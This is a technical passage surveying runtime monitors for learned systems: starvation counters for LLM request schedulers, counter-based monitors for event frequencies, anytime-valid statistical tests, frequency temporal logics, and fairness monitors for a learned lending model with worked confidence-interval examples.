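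Robust LTL is more useful for requirements of the form "if the environment always behaves, the system always behaves". In LTL, one lapse by the environment makes this formula permanently true, and the LTL₃ monitor outputs "satisfied" however badly the system then behaves. Robust LTL still requires the system to behave at least as well as the environment on its graded scale. If each has behaved well at least once, the output after the lapse is ???1, which at least does not mislead the operator into thinking that everything is fine. Mascle and colleagues suggest that a future monitor could report what would follow if the latest event repeated forever. That would show the drone's current state, which 0??1 does not.

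### A learned scheduler

A learned scheduler can starve requests on a server that runs a large language model. Such a server processes requests in batches, and a request takes longer the more text the model generates for it. Serving short requests first can reduce average latency. In *Efficient LLM Scheduling by Learning to Rank*, Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give the example of three requests that need 10, 2 and 1 seconds, at one token (a piece of text) per second. The average latency is 6.67 seconds per token if the requests run in order of arrival, with the longest first, and 1.27 if the shortest runs first. The server doesn't know the lengths in advance, so they trained a small language model to rank waiting requests by expected length. But if short requests keep arriving, a long one may never run.

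Their scheduler therefore includes a counter like the one above. At every scheduling step, it adds one to the count of each request left out of the batch and resets the count of each request in the batch. A request whose count reaches a threshold temporarily gets a higher priority. A monitor could use the same counter to raise an alarm, though whether and how it should force a delayed event to happen is a separate question.

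To run this counter, a monitor has to read when each request enters and leaves the queue and which requests are in each batch. It doesn't need the ranking model's scores or weights. It can raise an alarm when a request has waited more than k scheduling steps, but it cannot tell whether the cause is a bad ranking or too much traffic.

The alarm also misses two kinds of delay. First, the count restarts whenever a request runs, so a request that needs 1,000 steps and waits 100 steps before each one never exceeds k = 100, yet takes 101,000 steps to finish. Limiting total time requires a separate deadline. Second, if a user cancels a request and sends it again, the new request's count starts from zero. This is again the difference between weak and strong fairness, and a strong counter for each user, rather than each request, would catch the delay.

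*Ranking Before Serving* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses clock time in a similar scheduler, which by default raises a request's priority after it has waited two minutes. Clock time is closer to what users notice, since scheduling steps can vary in length. Unlike a step counter, it also keeps running if the scheduler hangs.

Learned scheduling is at an earlier stage inside operating systems. The SIGOPS article *LDOS*, by a team that wants to build an operating system around learned policies, lists runtime monitors among the research still needed. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such monitors and gives the example rule "No ready task should be starved for more than 100ms". A check can run at fixed intervals or whenever the system calls a particular function, such as the learned scheduler. Fixed intervals are safer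 for detecting starvation, because a scheduler that has stopped running triggers no checks. Saxena, Chen and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them as the system's normal behaviour becomes clear. Their worked example concerns storage delays, so it does not test the starvation rule.

Starvation sometimes appears first as a growing delay. In a constructed example, a learned allocator answers client B after waits of 5, 10, 20, 40 and then 80 steps. A monitor with k = 60 raises an alarm during the fifth wait. If it also output the longest wait so far, it would show the doubling by the end of the fourth. It could not report the doubling as a fairness violation, because the next wait might be short.

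The longest wait so far can also grow without anything being wrong. For the coin-flip scheduler, it is typically about 9 steps after a thousand decisions and about 19 after a million, even though the scheduler hasn't changed. An operator therefore has to check how fast it grows. Chance would add about one step each time the trace doubles in length, but waits that double from one answer to the next suggest that the service is gradually ceasing to answer B.

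## Monitoring how often events occur

Weak and strong fairness put no limit on how rarely the service answers client B, so an owner who wants B to receive a reasonable share of the replies has to specify a frequency. A finite-state monitor cannot check such a requirement in general.

An exact check that B has never received fewer replies than A needs counters that can grow without limit. Suppose a monitor has only *m* states. There are *m* + 1 possible prefixes consisting of zero to *m* replies to B, so two of them, with lengths *i* < *j*, must lead to the same state. If *j* replies to A follow, the requirement fails after the shorter prefix and holds after the longer one, but the monitor gives the same verdict for both. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (2021) notes that a fixed number of states can encode counts only up to a certain size, and that the monitor may underestimate larger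 counts.

### Statistics and counter monitors

*Monitoring Event Frequencies* (Ferrère, Henzinger and Kragl, 2020) defines a *statistic* as any function that assigns a value to each finite trace. Its examples include the mode and the median. The *mode* is the event type that occurs more often than every other type, and it is undefined if two types tie for most frequent. The *median* applies to events with an order, such as response times. It is the value with fewer than half of the events above it and fewer than half below it. For response times of 10, 20, 20, 50 and 900 milliseconds, the median is 20, but for 10 and 20 alone it is undefined.

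A *counter monitor* has finitely many control states and a fixed number of whole-number counters. At each event it can compare, copy and increment its counters, or reset them to zero. With one counter per event type, it can output the exact mode after every event. But the number of event types can be very large. For example, if each internet address that sends a request counts as a separate event type, IPv4 alone allows 4,294,967,296 addresses.

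### Why exact monitoring needs so many counters

A *real-time monitor* outputs the exact value of the statistic after every event. Ferrère and colleagues prove that a real-time monitor for the mode or the median needs a number of counters proportional to the number of event types.

The proof counts the prefixes that the monitor must distinguish. Suppose one prefix contains five b's, another contains seven, and neither contains an a. If both are followed by the same continuation, which has six more a's than b's and enough of each to outnumber all other events, the mode is a in the first case and b in the second. The monitor's configuration, meaning its control state and all counter values, must therefore differ after the two prefixes. The same argument works for any two prefixes without a's that differ in the count of some event type.

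With *k* event types, there are (*n* + 1)^(*k* − 1) prefixes in which *a* never occurs and each other type occurs between 0 and *n* times, with the types in a fixed order. The monitor needs a different configuration for each prefix. Each prefix has at most *n*(*k* − 1) events, so if each counter rises by at most one per event, a monitor with *m* control states and *c* counters can reach at most *m*(*n*(*k* − 1) + 1)^*c* configurations while reading these prefixes. As *n* grows, this bound grows like *n*^*c*, while the number of prefixes grows like *n*^(*k* − 1). If the monitor has fewer than *k* − 1 counters, the prefixes outnumber the reachable configurations for large enough *n*, and the monitor gives a wrong answer on some trace. Ferrère and colleagues sometimes state the bound as *k*, but their proof gives *k* − 1.

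Fixing the number of a's at zero is necessary because adding one to every count never changes the mode. With only the event types a, b and c, the prefixes "aabc" and "a" have the same mode after every continuation, so a monitor does not need to distinguish them.

### Limit monitoring with four counters

An operator often wants to know which event type is most common in the long run, not which has been most common so far at each step. If any event can happen next, no finite prefix of the run can settle this, because a long enough continuation can outweigh it. But if the system is random and its probabilities stay the same, its past behaviour is a good guide to its future behaviour.

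A statistic *converges* to a value if it tends to that value with probability 1 (*almost surely*) as the trace grows. For the mode, this means that one event type eventually becomes the most frequent and remains so. A *limit monitor* converges to the same value whenever the statistic converges, and does not converge otherwise. Its output at any given step may be wrong. Every real-time monitor is also a limit monitor, but a limit monitor can be far smaller.

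Ferrère and colleagues' mode monitor divides the trace into chunks of 1, 2, 3, 4, … events. In each chunk it counts only two event types, a *champion*, which is its current estimate of the mode, and a *challenger*. It needs four counters, for the champion's count, the challenger's count, the length of the chunk and the position within it. It also stores the names of the two event types, which takes 64 bits for IPv4 addresses. It works as follows:

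1. The first event of the trace becomes both champion and challenger. Both counts start at zero, and the next chunk has length 2.
2. At the start of each later chunk, the monitor compares the two counts from the previous chunk. Unless the champion's count is strictly higher, the challenger becomes champion. The first event of the new chunk becomes the new challenger, and both counts return to zero.
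3. For every event in the chunk, including the first, the monitor adds one to the champion's count if the event is of the champion's type, and one to the challenger's count if it is of the challenger's type.
4. At the end of a chunk, the monitor increases the chunk length by one and returns the position to 1. Otherwise it only moves the position forward.
5. After every event, it outputs the champion.

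To illustrate this, Ferrère and colleagues drew letters independently, with probability 0.5 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.2 for c. The table shows the monitor's progress through the first sixteen letters, divided into chunks.

| Chunk | Events | Champion | Challenger | Champion's count | Challenger's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | c | c | tied | tied |
| 2 | b b | c | b | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | a b a | b | a | 1 | 2 |
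| 4 | c a a b | a | c | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | c a c a a | a | c | 3 | 2 |
| 6 (first event) | a | a | a | 1 | 1 |

The monitor outputs c for the first three events, b for the next three and a from the seventh onwards. The exact mode is still b at the seventh event, with three b's against two a's and two c's, and it settles on a only at the twelfth. The early switch was lucky, because a beat b by a single event in the third chunk. The tie in the sixth chunk doesn't change the output, because champion and challenger are the same type.

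The median monitor has the same structure. It keeps one candidate value and counts the events above and below it in each chunk. If too many lie above, the candidate moves up to the next value, and if too many lie below, it moves down. The published version uses six counters, but four are enough if the monitor checks the two conditions in alternate chunks. The candidate moves only one value per chunk, so if it starts 1,000 values from the median, it takes at least 1,000 chunks, or about half a million events, to get there.

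### Why the monitor converges

The proof assumes that a connected Markov chain generates the events. A *Markov chain* is a random process that moves among a set of states, here finite, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state produces one event, and several states may produce the same one. The chain is *connected* if every state can eventually lead to every other. Independent draws, as in the example, are a special case.

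By the classical ergodic theorem, the share of time a connected chain spends in each state converges almost surely to one divided by the average number of steps between visits to that state. Adding up these limits for all states that produce an event gives the event's long-run frequency. The mode converges if and only if one event type has a strictly higher long-run frequency than all others.

The mode monitor then converges to this event type, a, if a is the most frequent event in every chunk from some chunk onwards and becomes the challenger at least once after that point. When it does, it wins its chunk, becomes champion and never loses again.

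The ergodic theorem does not guarantee the first condition, because it concerns prefixes rather than chunks. Each prefix includes all the events of the previous one, so an unusual stretch has less effect as the trace grows. Chunks share no events, so earlier events cannot offset an unusual chunk. If every chunk had ten events, a chunk in the example would contain no a's with probability 1 in 1,024. A champion a would lose each such chunk, so it would keep losing its position forever.

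Growing chunks prevent this because unusual chunks become rare quickly enough. Consider independent random values with mean zero, and let M be the average of their fourth powers. The sum of *n* such values has an average fourth power of at most 3M*n*², so the average over a chunk of length *n* has one of at most 3M/*n*². These bounds add up to a finite total over all chunks, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite. The chunk averages therefore tend to zero almost surely. Ferrère and colleagues extend this to Markov chains by applying it to the gaps between visits to a state, which are independent of one another. By their new ergodic theorem, frequencies also converge over separate chunks if the chunks keep growing, even if they overlap or leave gaps. The proof needs chunk lengths that grow at least linearly, though Ferrère and colleagues suspect that slower growth would be enough.

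The second condition can fail, although Ferrère and colleagues argue that every mode becomes the challenger infinitely often because chunks start at irregular positions. The starting positions are 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and so on, none of which is a multiple of 3. For example, a chain could repeat three steps, producing b or c with equal probability, then d or e with equal probability, then a. The mode is a, which has frequency 1/3, while each of the others has frequency 1/6. But a occurs only at multiples of 3, so it never becomes the challenger, and the monitor never outputs it.

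Two other rules that Ferrère and colleagues mention avoid this problem. The monitor can choose each challenger at random from all event types, or go through the types in a fixed cycle. Both are very slow when there are many types. One cycle through all IPv4 addresses takes about 4.3 billion chunks, which contain 2^63 events. At a million events per second, that is about 292,000 years of traffic. The monitor could instead use the first event as the challenger in most chunks and the next type in the cycle in the rest. This would keep the guarantee and, on ordinary traffic, most of the speed.

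### Frequency formulas

The same method works for a language of properties. An atomic *frequency formula* compares a weighted sum of event frequencies with a constant, as in 2f_a − 3f_b > 0, where f_a is the frequency of event a. The weights and the constant are integers. "And", "or" and "not" combine atomic formulas into larger ones. For example, "some event type is the mode" means that for some a, f_a > f_b for every other b.

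Ferrère and colleagues also give the example of a web server that might favour some clients. Their formula requires that no event be 100 times as frequent as another, which means f_a < 100 · f_b for every pair of different events a and b.

They prove that four counters are enough for a limit monitor of any frequency formula over connected Markov chains. The monitor evaluates the atomic formulas one at a time, each on its own chunk. Two counters again track the chunk's length and the current position. The other two add up the positive and the negative terms of the current atomic formula. The control state records the results. After the last atomic formula, the monitor combines them into a new estimate and starts again with longer chunks.

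The result also covers patterns of events, because the control states can recognise a pattern while the counters count its occurrences. A monitor could therefore estimate how often B waits more than three steps for a reply, whereas the counter monitor for bounded fairness reports only that such a wait has occurred.

### How long convergence takes

The four-counter theorem gives no error bound at any finite time. Ferrère and colleagues prove a rate of convergence only for the exact mode, and only for independent draws from two event types. If a has probability *p* > 1/2, the exact mode after *n* events is a with probability at least

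1 − (4*p*(1 − *p*))^⌊*n*/2⌋.

For *p* = 0.6, this is about 98% after 200 events. For *p* = 0.51, reaching 99% takes about 23,000 events. They report that the calculation seems to become intractable with three or more event types.

For the web server, convergence can be extremely slow. With 1,000 equally active clients, the monitor must make 999,000 comparisons. The comparison f_a < 100 · f_b fails whenever b is absent from the chunk, since the count of a cannot be less than zero. The chunks must be about 13,800 events long before the expected number of such failures drops below one per round. By then the monitor has read about 9.5 × 10¹³ events, or three years of traffic at a million requests per second. A thousand ordinary counters would fit in 8 kilobytes and give the answer in a fraction of a second. Four counters make sense when there are too many event types for a table and a few of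 them account for most events.

Other monitors for Markov chains do give finite-time guarantees, but they can require a lot of memory or prior knowledge of the system. The algorithm in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* attaches an error bound to every estimate, but the number of registers it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the specification. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, covers recurrence properties such as GF reply, for which an LTL₃ monitor never gives a verdict. His monitor observes the system's states and needs a known lower limit on the probability of every possible transition. It builds a chain from the states and transitions seen so far. The property has probability either 0 or 1 in that chain, and the monitor outputs "false" or "true" accordingly.

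Each verdict has a confidence level based on how much better this chain fits the trace than any chain that would give the opposite verdict. Suppose the system has been moving among a few states, visiting each at least 1,000 times without ever leaving the group. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, and one of these states has an exit, the chance that the system would not have taken it in 1,000 visits is at most about 1 in 23,000. Fischer proves that the verdict is eventually correct and that the confidence then grows without limit. The minimum probability is a strong assumption for a learned component, which may have very rare behaviours.

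### Drift and retraining

All these results assume that the probabilities never change, but they may change when a developer retrains a learned component or its users change their habits. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, show that without any such assumption no monitor can estimate a long-run frequency. Their example is a coin that always lands tails up to step *k* and always heads afterwards. The long-run frequency of heads is 1 if the switch happens and 0 if it never does. After any number of tails, the switch may still come, so the only interval sure to contain the answer is the whole range from 0 to 1. A monitor can still track the frequency so far exactly, using a single register.

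The mode monitor may still work reasonably well after a single change. Suppose a learned router sends 50% of requests to server a, 30% to b and 20% to c. After a million requests, retraining swaps the shares of a and b. By then the chunks are about 1,400 events long, so b will probably become champion after a few chunks, or several thousand events. A monitor that counts every event since the start needs another million events before b overtakes a. The chunk monitor reacts faster because it discards old counts, but its chunks keep growing, so it reacts more slowly over time.

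Ferrère and colleagues also leave open what happens when the system makes choices that are not random. Such a system can produce certain events only when the monitor is not counting them, and an attacker could exploit this because the chunk boundaries are predictable. Ferrère and colleagues suggest that monitors for such systems may have to make random choices themselves.

### Sliding windows and discounted averages

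Even a correct long-run average can hide starvation. If the service alternates between A and B for a million steps and then serves only A for 10,000, B's share falls only from 50% to 49.5%. A *sliding window* avoids this by counting only the latest events, such as the last 1,000.

An exact count over a window takes much more memory than a count from the start. Suppose the monitor counts errors among the last 1,000 events, and 1,000 events without errors follow. The count drops each time an old error leaves the window, so the sequence of counts shows where the errors were. The monitor must therefore have stored at least one bit for each of the 1,000 events. If the window is a period of time, the number of events in it grows with the event rate, and Basin and colleagues tried to make a monitor's memory use independent of that rate. For a one-minute window, a monitor can use less memory by storing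 one count per second and adding up the last sixty, if an inaccuracy of up to a second at the edge of the window is acceptable.

A *discounted average* needs only one register. After each event, the monitor multiplies the old average by a factor *r* slightly below 1 and adds 1 − *r* if the event was a reply to B. With *r* = 0.99, B's share in the example falls from 50% to below 10% after about 160 steps without a reply. The average over the whole trace would take four million steps to fall that far. A smaller *r* lets the monitor detect changes sooner but makes it more sensitive to chance.

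In *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2026) also give weight to later events, so a service can make up for favouring A by answering B soon afterwards. The monitor then has to wait before it can judge each moment. If each later event counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the unseen future still has a weight of almost 1% after 43 further events. When the average is very close to the permitted limit, even a tiny remaining weight can change the verdict, so no fixed waiting time is enough for exact verdicts. Henzinger and colleagues therefore allow wrong verdicts when the average is within a small margin of the limit, which makes the waiting time finite. While it waits, the monitor may have to keep separate running sums for several moments at once. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a monitor that has to wait *k* steps needs at least *k* registers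 in the worst case.

### A false-alarm rate in past-time LTL

The temporal logics for finite-state monitors also cannot express windowed rates. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, consider an automated checker that raises alarms. Boolean past-time LTL can express the rule that a drift alarm must come within *k* steps, but not a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window, because it has no arithmetic.

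For a window with a fixed number of alarms, a finite encoding can replace the arithmetic. If at most 5 of the last 100 alarms may be false, a formula can forbid every combination of six false alarms among them, but there are 1,192,052,400 such combinations. A hand-written monitor needs to store only the positions of the six latest false alarms.

A limit on the proportion of alarms in the last hour that are false has no finite encoding if the number of alarms per hour has no maximum. With enough false alarms in the hour, a finite-state monitor must reach the same state after two different numbers of them. Some number of correct alarms would then bring the proportion within the limit in one case but not the other, yet the monitor would give the same verdict in both. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues recommend a first-order logic with aggregation, such as MonPoly's, or a stream language. With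 either, someone has to establish which alarms were false before the monitor can count them.

### Tests that allow constant checking

A high rate in a window may be due to chance. Ordinary hypothesis tests bound the probability of a false alarm for a single check made at a time fixed in advance. A monitor checks after every event, and Cano and colleagues note that if the error probability applies to each step separately, the monitor is almost certain to make a mistake at some point on an endless run.

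*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that remains valid however often the monitor checks. A *barrier certificate* is a function of a system's state that supports a proof of safety, provided its expected value never rises from one step to the next. If the function is learned, this condition may fail in operation. The monitor starts with a score of 1. After each step, it multiplies the score by 1 + λδ, where δ is the observed change in the function and λ is a non-negative number chosen before the step and small enough to keep the score from becoming negative. If the condition holds, the expected score never rises, and Ville's inequality limits the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α to at most α. A monitor that raises an alarm at that level therefore has at most an α probability of a false alarm over the whole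 run.

The same test works for a rate. Suppose the service may miss its deadline with probability at most 10% on each request, regardless of what happened before. Let δ be 0.9 for a miss and −0.1 for an on-time reply. With λ = 2, a miss multiplies the score by 2.8 and an on-time reply multiplies it by 0.8. At a miss rate of exactly 10%, the expected factor is 1. For a false-alarm probability of 1%, the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 100.

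| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | miss | on time | miss | miss | on time | miss | miss |
| Score | 2.8 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 17.6 | 14.0 | 39.3 | 110.2 |

The alarm comes at the seventh request. If the true miss rate is 30%, the score takes about 30 requests on average to grow a hundredfold. This test needs no Markov chain, and its guarantee still holds after retraining as long as the miss probability stays at or below 10%.

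However, the test reacts slowly after a long period of good service. After 1,000 requests with a miss rate of 5%, the score is typically around e^−160. If the rate then jumps to 30%, it takes about another 1,100 requests to trigger the alarm. Cao and colleagues limit this delay by starting a new test for each episode of operation, but the false-alarm bound then applies to each episode separately. A thousand episodes with α = 1% could produce ten false alarms on average. The test also has no matching bound on missed violations, so the absence of an alarm does not show that the miss rate is acceptable.

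Cao and colleagues combined such monitors with a preset intervention in an experiment with a learned robot policy that takes images and language as input. The combination reduced the number of unsafe runs, and the monitoring took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step.

### Frequencies inside temporal logic

Frequency formulas cannot express order in time, as in "most steps before the first crash were idle". Several logics add frequencies to LTL. One of them, *frequency LTL*, gives the until operator a minimum ratio. The formula a U^≥1/2 b requires a b before which at least half of the positions have an a. Bollig, Decker and Leucker (2020), in *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"*, give the trace c b a a b b followed by c forever. The b at the second position does not qualify, because no a precedes it. The b at the fifth position does, because two of the four earlier positions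 have an a, so the trace satisfies the formula.

Bollig, Decker and Leucker prove that satisfiability is undecidable for frequency LTL, correcting a flawed proof from 2012. No algorithm can determine, for every formula, whether some trace satisfies it. This rules out a general counterpart of the LTL₃ construction, because an LTL₃ monitor outputs "violated" on the empty prefix exactly when no trace satisfies the formula. An algorithm that built such monitors for every frequency LTL formula would therefore decide satisfiability.

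Much weaker logics can also be undecidable. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn (2020), in *"Most of" leads to undecidability*, study a logic on finite traces whose only temporal operator is "eventually", and add an operator that is true when at least half of the past positions satisfy a condition. Satisfiability and model checking are then both undecidable. Both are also undecidable if the added operator is instead true when an event is among the most frequent so far. Restricting the use of negation makes satisfiability decidable again.

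Evaluating such past-time operators on an observed trace remains easy. To check "at least half of the past positions satisfy p", a monitor only needs to count the positions so far and those that satisfy p. A runtime monitor can therefore use these logics if it reports the current value of a formula and does not try to anticipate every possible continuation.

Anticipation becomes easy again for simple frequency targets if the trace has a known length. *A Linear Temporal Logic of Frequencies on Finite Series of Events* (Antonelli, Buda and colleagues, 2026) defines a logic for checking whether a finite series can still reach a target frequency. Suppose exactly K of a series' N events should be of a certain type. If *c* of the first *t* events are of that type, the series can still meet the target when *c* ≤ K and *c* + (N − *t*) ≥ K.

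Their example is an image generator that should produce three men and three women in six pictures of engineers. If the first three pictures show men, the target can still be met only if the next three all show women. If the fourth picture also shows a man, the target becomes impossible, and the monitor can report this two pictures before the end. The logic can also express the probability of success, if the generator's probabilities are known. If each picture independently shows a woman with probability 25%, the chance of success after three pictures of men is 1 in 64, so an operator might reasonably intervene before the fourth picture.

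## Monitoring whether a learned decision-maker treats groups equally

The image generator had a target for six pictures, so its monitor only had to count. A lender that approves loans with a learned model has no such target. Its monitor usually checks whether the model is equally likely to approve applicants from two groups, A and B, and has to estimate those probabilities from the model's observed decisions.

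### Two metrics

*Demographic parity* compares the approval probabilities of the two groups. The gap is

P(approve | A) − P(approve | B),

where P(approve | A) is the probability that the lender approves an applicant, given that the applicant belongs to group A. A gap of zero is perfect parity, and a specification usually allows a small margin. *Disparate impact* uses the ratio of the two probabilities instead, which should be close to 1.

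*Equal opportunity* considers only applicants who would repay:

P(approve | A, would repay) − P(approve | B, would repay).

The two metrics can give different results. Suppose 80% of applicants in group A and 70% in group B would repay, and the lender approves exactly those people. The equal-opportunity gap is zero, but the demographic-parity gap is ten percentage points.

Demographic parity needs only the groups and the decisions. Equal opportunity is harder to monitor, because the lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness*, use Bayes' rule to rewrite the term for group A as

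P(repay | A, approve) · P(approve | A) ÷ P(would repay | A),

and the term for B likewise. A monitor can estimate the first two factors from the trace. The last one is the share of all the group's applicants who would repay, and they assume that this is a known constant.

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of applicants in each group who would repay. Suppose the lender approves 62% of A's applicants and 55% of B's, and 90% of the approved applicants in each group repay. If 80% of A's applicants and 70% of B's would repay, the lender approves about 70% of the repayers in A and 71% in B. If 80% would repay in both groups, the lender approves only about 62% of B's repayers, eight points below A. The trace doesn't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the lender may be approving anything from 52% of B's repayers, if all of B's rejected applicants would have repaid,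 to 100%, if none would.

### Metrics as arithmetic expressions

Henzinger and colleagues model the lender and its applicants as a Markov chain with unknown probabilities. Each round begins in a start state and moves to A or B when an applicant arrives. It then moves to a decision and, after an approval, to repayment or default. The model assumes the chain's probabilities never change, which rules out retraining while the monitor runs.

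A specification is an arithmetic expression over the chain's transition probabilities. Let v(i, j) be the probability of moving from state i to state j, and let "A-approved" and "B-approved" be the two approval states. Then

- demographic parity is v(A, A-approved) − v(B, B-approved)
- disparate impact is v(A, A-approved) ÷ v(B, B-approved)
- equal opportunity is v(A-approved, repaid) · v(A, A-approved) ÷ c_A, minus the same expression for B, where c_A and c_B are the assumed repayment shares.

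The language can also express measures that don't compare two groups. In another example, a college announces a cutoff for its entrance exam, and qualified students pay for tutoring to reach it. The *social burden* is the average amount they spend, which is the sum of each possible amount multiplied by its probability.

### The running estimate

A monitor needs two counters to estimate v(A, A-approved) alone, one for A's applicants and one for those approved. To estimate a difference between groups, it can compute a separate interval for each group and subtract one from the other, as an earlier system by Albarghouthi and Vinitsky does. But the errors add up, and each interval needs a higher confidence level for both to hold at once. For long expressions, the resulting interval soon becomes too wide to use.

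The *frequentist* monitor of Henzinger and colleagues estimates the whole expression at once. For demographic parity it pairs the first applicant from A with the first from B, the second with the second, and so on. Each pair gets the value 1 if the lender approved only A's applicant, −1 if it approved only B's, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of a pair is exactly the demographic-parity gap, so the average over all pairs estimates the gap. Hoeffding's inequality supplies the error. The average of *n* independent values between *l* and *u* lies within

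ε = (*u* − *l*) · √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

of the expected value with probability at least 1 − δ.

Only one move can be observed per visit to a state. If an expression multiplies the probabilities of two different moves from the same state, the monitor takes the two factors from separate visits, which are independent. If an expression contains division, the monitor rewrites it as a + b ÷ c, where a, b and c contain no division. It then estimates the three parts separately, each with a third of the permitted error probability.

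If many applicants from A arrive before any from B, the monitor accumulates unpaired outcomes. It doesn't have to store their order, because independent outcomes have the same distribution in any order. It keeps only the counts and draws a random order when it needs one, so two copies of the monitor can output slightly different intervals for the same trace.

In the worst case, the rewriting makes an expression exponentially longer, and the memory and time per event grow with it. If the expression has at most one division, not counting division by constants, both grow only quadratically with its length. All the metrics above meet this condition.

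### A worked example

Suppose the monitor has seen 1,000 decisions for each group, with approval rates of 0.62 and 0.55. For 95% joint confidence, each group's interval can have at most a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an error of √(ln 80 / 2,000), or about 0.047, for each rate. The gap is 0.07 ± 0.094, or between −0.024 and 0.164, so the data are compatible with equal treatment. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of decisions, 4,000 decisions per group would halve it, and the same rates would then give a gap of 0.07 ± 0.047, which excludes zero.

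Other ways of applying the same inequality give narrower intervals. Pairing the applicants reduces the error slightly. Treating the two groups' decisions as independent reduces it more, to √((1/*n*_A + 1/*n*_B) · ln(2/δ) / 2), where *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers of decisions for each group. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues suggest this approach for a related monitor in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*.

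| Method | 1,000 per group | 4,000 per group | 10,000 for A, 1,000 for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | ± 0.094 | ± 0.047 | ± 0.062 |
| Paired applicants | ± 0.086 | ± 0.043 | ± 0.086 |
| Independent groups | ± 0.061 | ± 0.030 | ± 0.045 |

With the third method, 1,000 decisions per group are enough for the interval to exclude zero. The last column shows that pairing works less well when the groups differ greatly in size, because most of the larger group's decisions have no partner and go unused. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* describes the paired estimate as always at least as accurate as separate intervals, but that holds only if the groups are of similar size.

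A monitor can also use an interval to check whether the gap is within a limit. If the gap may be at most five percentage points, the verdict is "satisfied" when the whole interval lies within the limit, "violated" when it lies entirely outside, and "inconclusive" otherwise. After 4,000 decisions per group, the separate intervals put the gap between 0.023 and 0.117, which rules out perfect parity but makes the verdict on the five-point limit "inconclusive". With the same approval rates, a verdict of "violated" would take about 22,000 decisions per group. Unlike an LTL₃ verdict, it would have a small probability of being wrong, and later decisions might reverse it.

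### Starting from a prior belief

The *Bayesian* monitor in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* starts with a prior over the transition probabilities, which works like counts of imaginary earlier events. It adds the real events to these counts, computes the mean and variance of the expression, and outputs the interval mean ± √(variance/δ), which follows from Chebyshev's inequality.

If every approval rate is equally plausible at the start, the estimated gap in the example is 0.07 ± 0.098 after 1,000 decisions per group and 0.07 ± 0.049 after 4,000. These intervals are a little wider than the separate Hoeffding intervals. A stronger prior changes the estimate itself. If the operator's belief carries as much weight as 1,000 earlier applicants per group, with a 60% approval rate in both groups, the estimated gap after 1,000 real decisions per group is 0.035 ± 0.069.

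A good prior helps the Bayesian monitor find the right answer sooner, but the guarantee holds only relative to that prior. A lender and a regulator with different priors can reach different verdicts from the same trace. The frequentist monitor therefore seems better for an outside audit. The Bayesian monitor can need less computation for some expressions, because the amount it needs is quadratic for any weighted sum of products and quotients of single variables, however many divisions the sum contains.

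Henzinger and colleagues tested both monitors on simulated Markov chains, using a 2017 laptop. They plotted 95% intervals averaged over ten runs.

| Property | Operators in the expression | Frequentist: time per event, registers | Bayesian: time per event, registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, biased lender | 1 | 13.0 µs, 15 | 29.3 µs, 17 |
| Equal opportunity, fair lender | 5 | 21.6 µs, 29 | 31.0 µs, 27 |
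| Social burden, college admission | 19 | 53.8 µs, 46 | 184.6 µs, 102 |

The frequentist intervals were centred on the true values, while the Bayesian intervals varied widely with the prior and often missed the true value. The experiments confirm that the monitors are fast and that they work when the system is a Markov chain, as all the simulated systems were by construction. The experiments don't test whether a real lender behaves like a Markov chain.

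### An interval for every moment

The 95% guarantee in the worked example, like the error bound of an ordinary test, applies only to a single check at a time chosen in advance. If an auditor checks the interval after every decision and announces bias as soon as it excludes zero, then on an endless run at least one interval is almost certain to be wrong.

This happens because new evidence gradually outweighs the old. After a million decisions, the first thousand hardly affect the average, so the estimate is almost independent of the one at a thousand, and the interval around it has its own chance of missing the true value. This chance never shrinks, because the interval narrows only as fast as the typical error does.

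*Monitoring of Static Fairness* distinguishes two guarantees. A *pointwise sound* monitor is right at each individual step with probability 1 − δ. A *uniformly sound* monitor is right at all steps simultaneously with probability 1 − δ. A simple way to achieve uniform soundness is to divide the permitted failure probability δ among the steps. If step *t* is allowed a failure probability of 6δ/(π²*t*²), these probabilities add up to δ over all steps, and the term ln(2/δ) in Hoeffding's formula becomes ln(π²*t*²/(3δ)).

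Cano and colleagues give a formula that grows more slowly, based on work by Howard and colleagues on intervals that hold at all times. For a single rate after *t* ≥ 2 decisions, the error is

ε = √(1.1 · (2 ln(π ln *t* / √6) + ln(2/δ)) / *t*).

Keeping the interval valid at every time adds the logarithm of a logarithm, which hardly grows, and a larger constant to the error formula. In the worked example with separate intervals, the error becomes 0.196 after 1,000 decisions per group and 0.100 after 4,000. The simple division gives 0.193 and 0.104, so the more refined formula gives a smaller error only on long runs. With either formula, the interval after 4,000 decisions per group no longer excludes zero. If the approval rates stay the same, the pointwise interval excludes zero after about 1,800 decisions per group, and Cano and colleagues' uniform interval after about 8,300. The pointwise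 interval is enough for an auditor who will read the result once, on a fixed date, but a monitor that raises alarms needs the uniform one.

### Past decisions and the current rate

"How fair is the lender?" can be a question about the decisions it has made or about the probabilities behind them. Cano and colleagues separate the two by treating each decision as the toss of a coin whose bias may change from one toss to the next. They define three measures:

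- *Outcome fairness* is the share of heads so far.
- *Bias fairness* is the average of the coins' biases so far.
- *Current fairness* is the bias of the latest coin.

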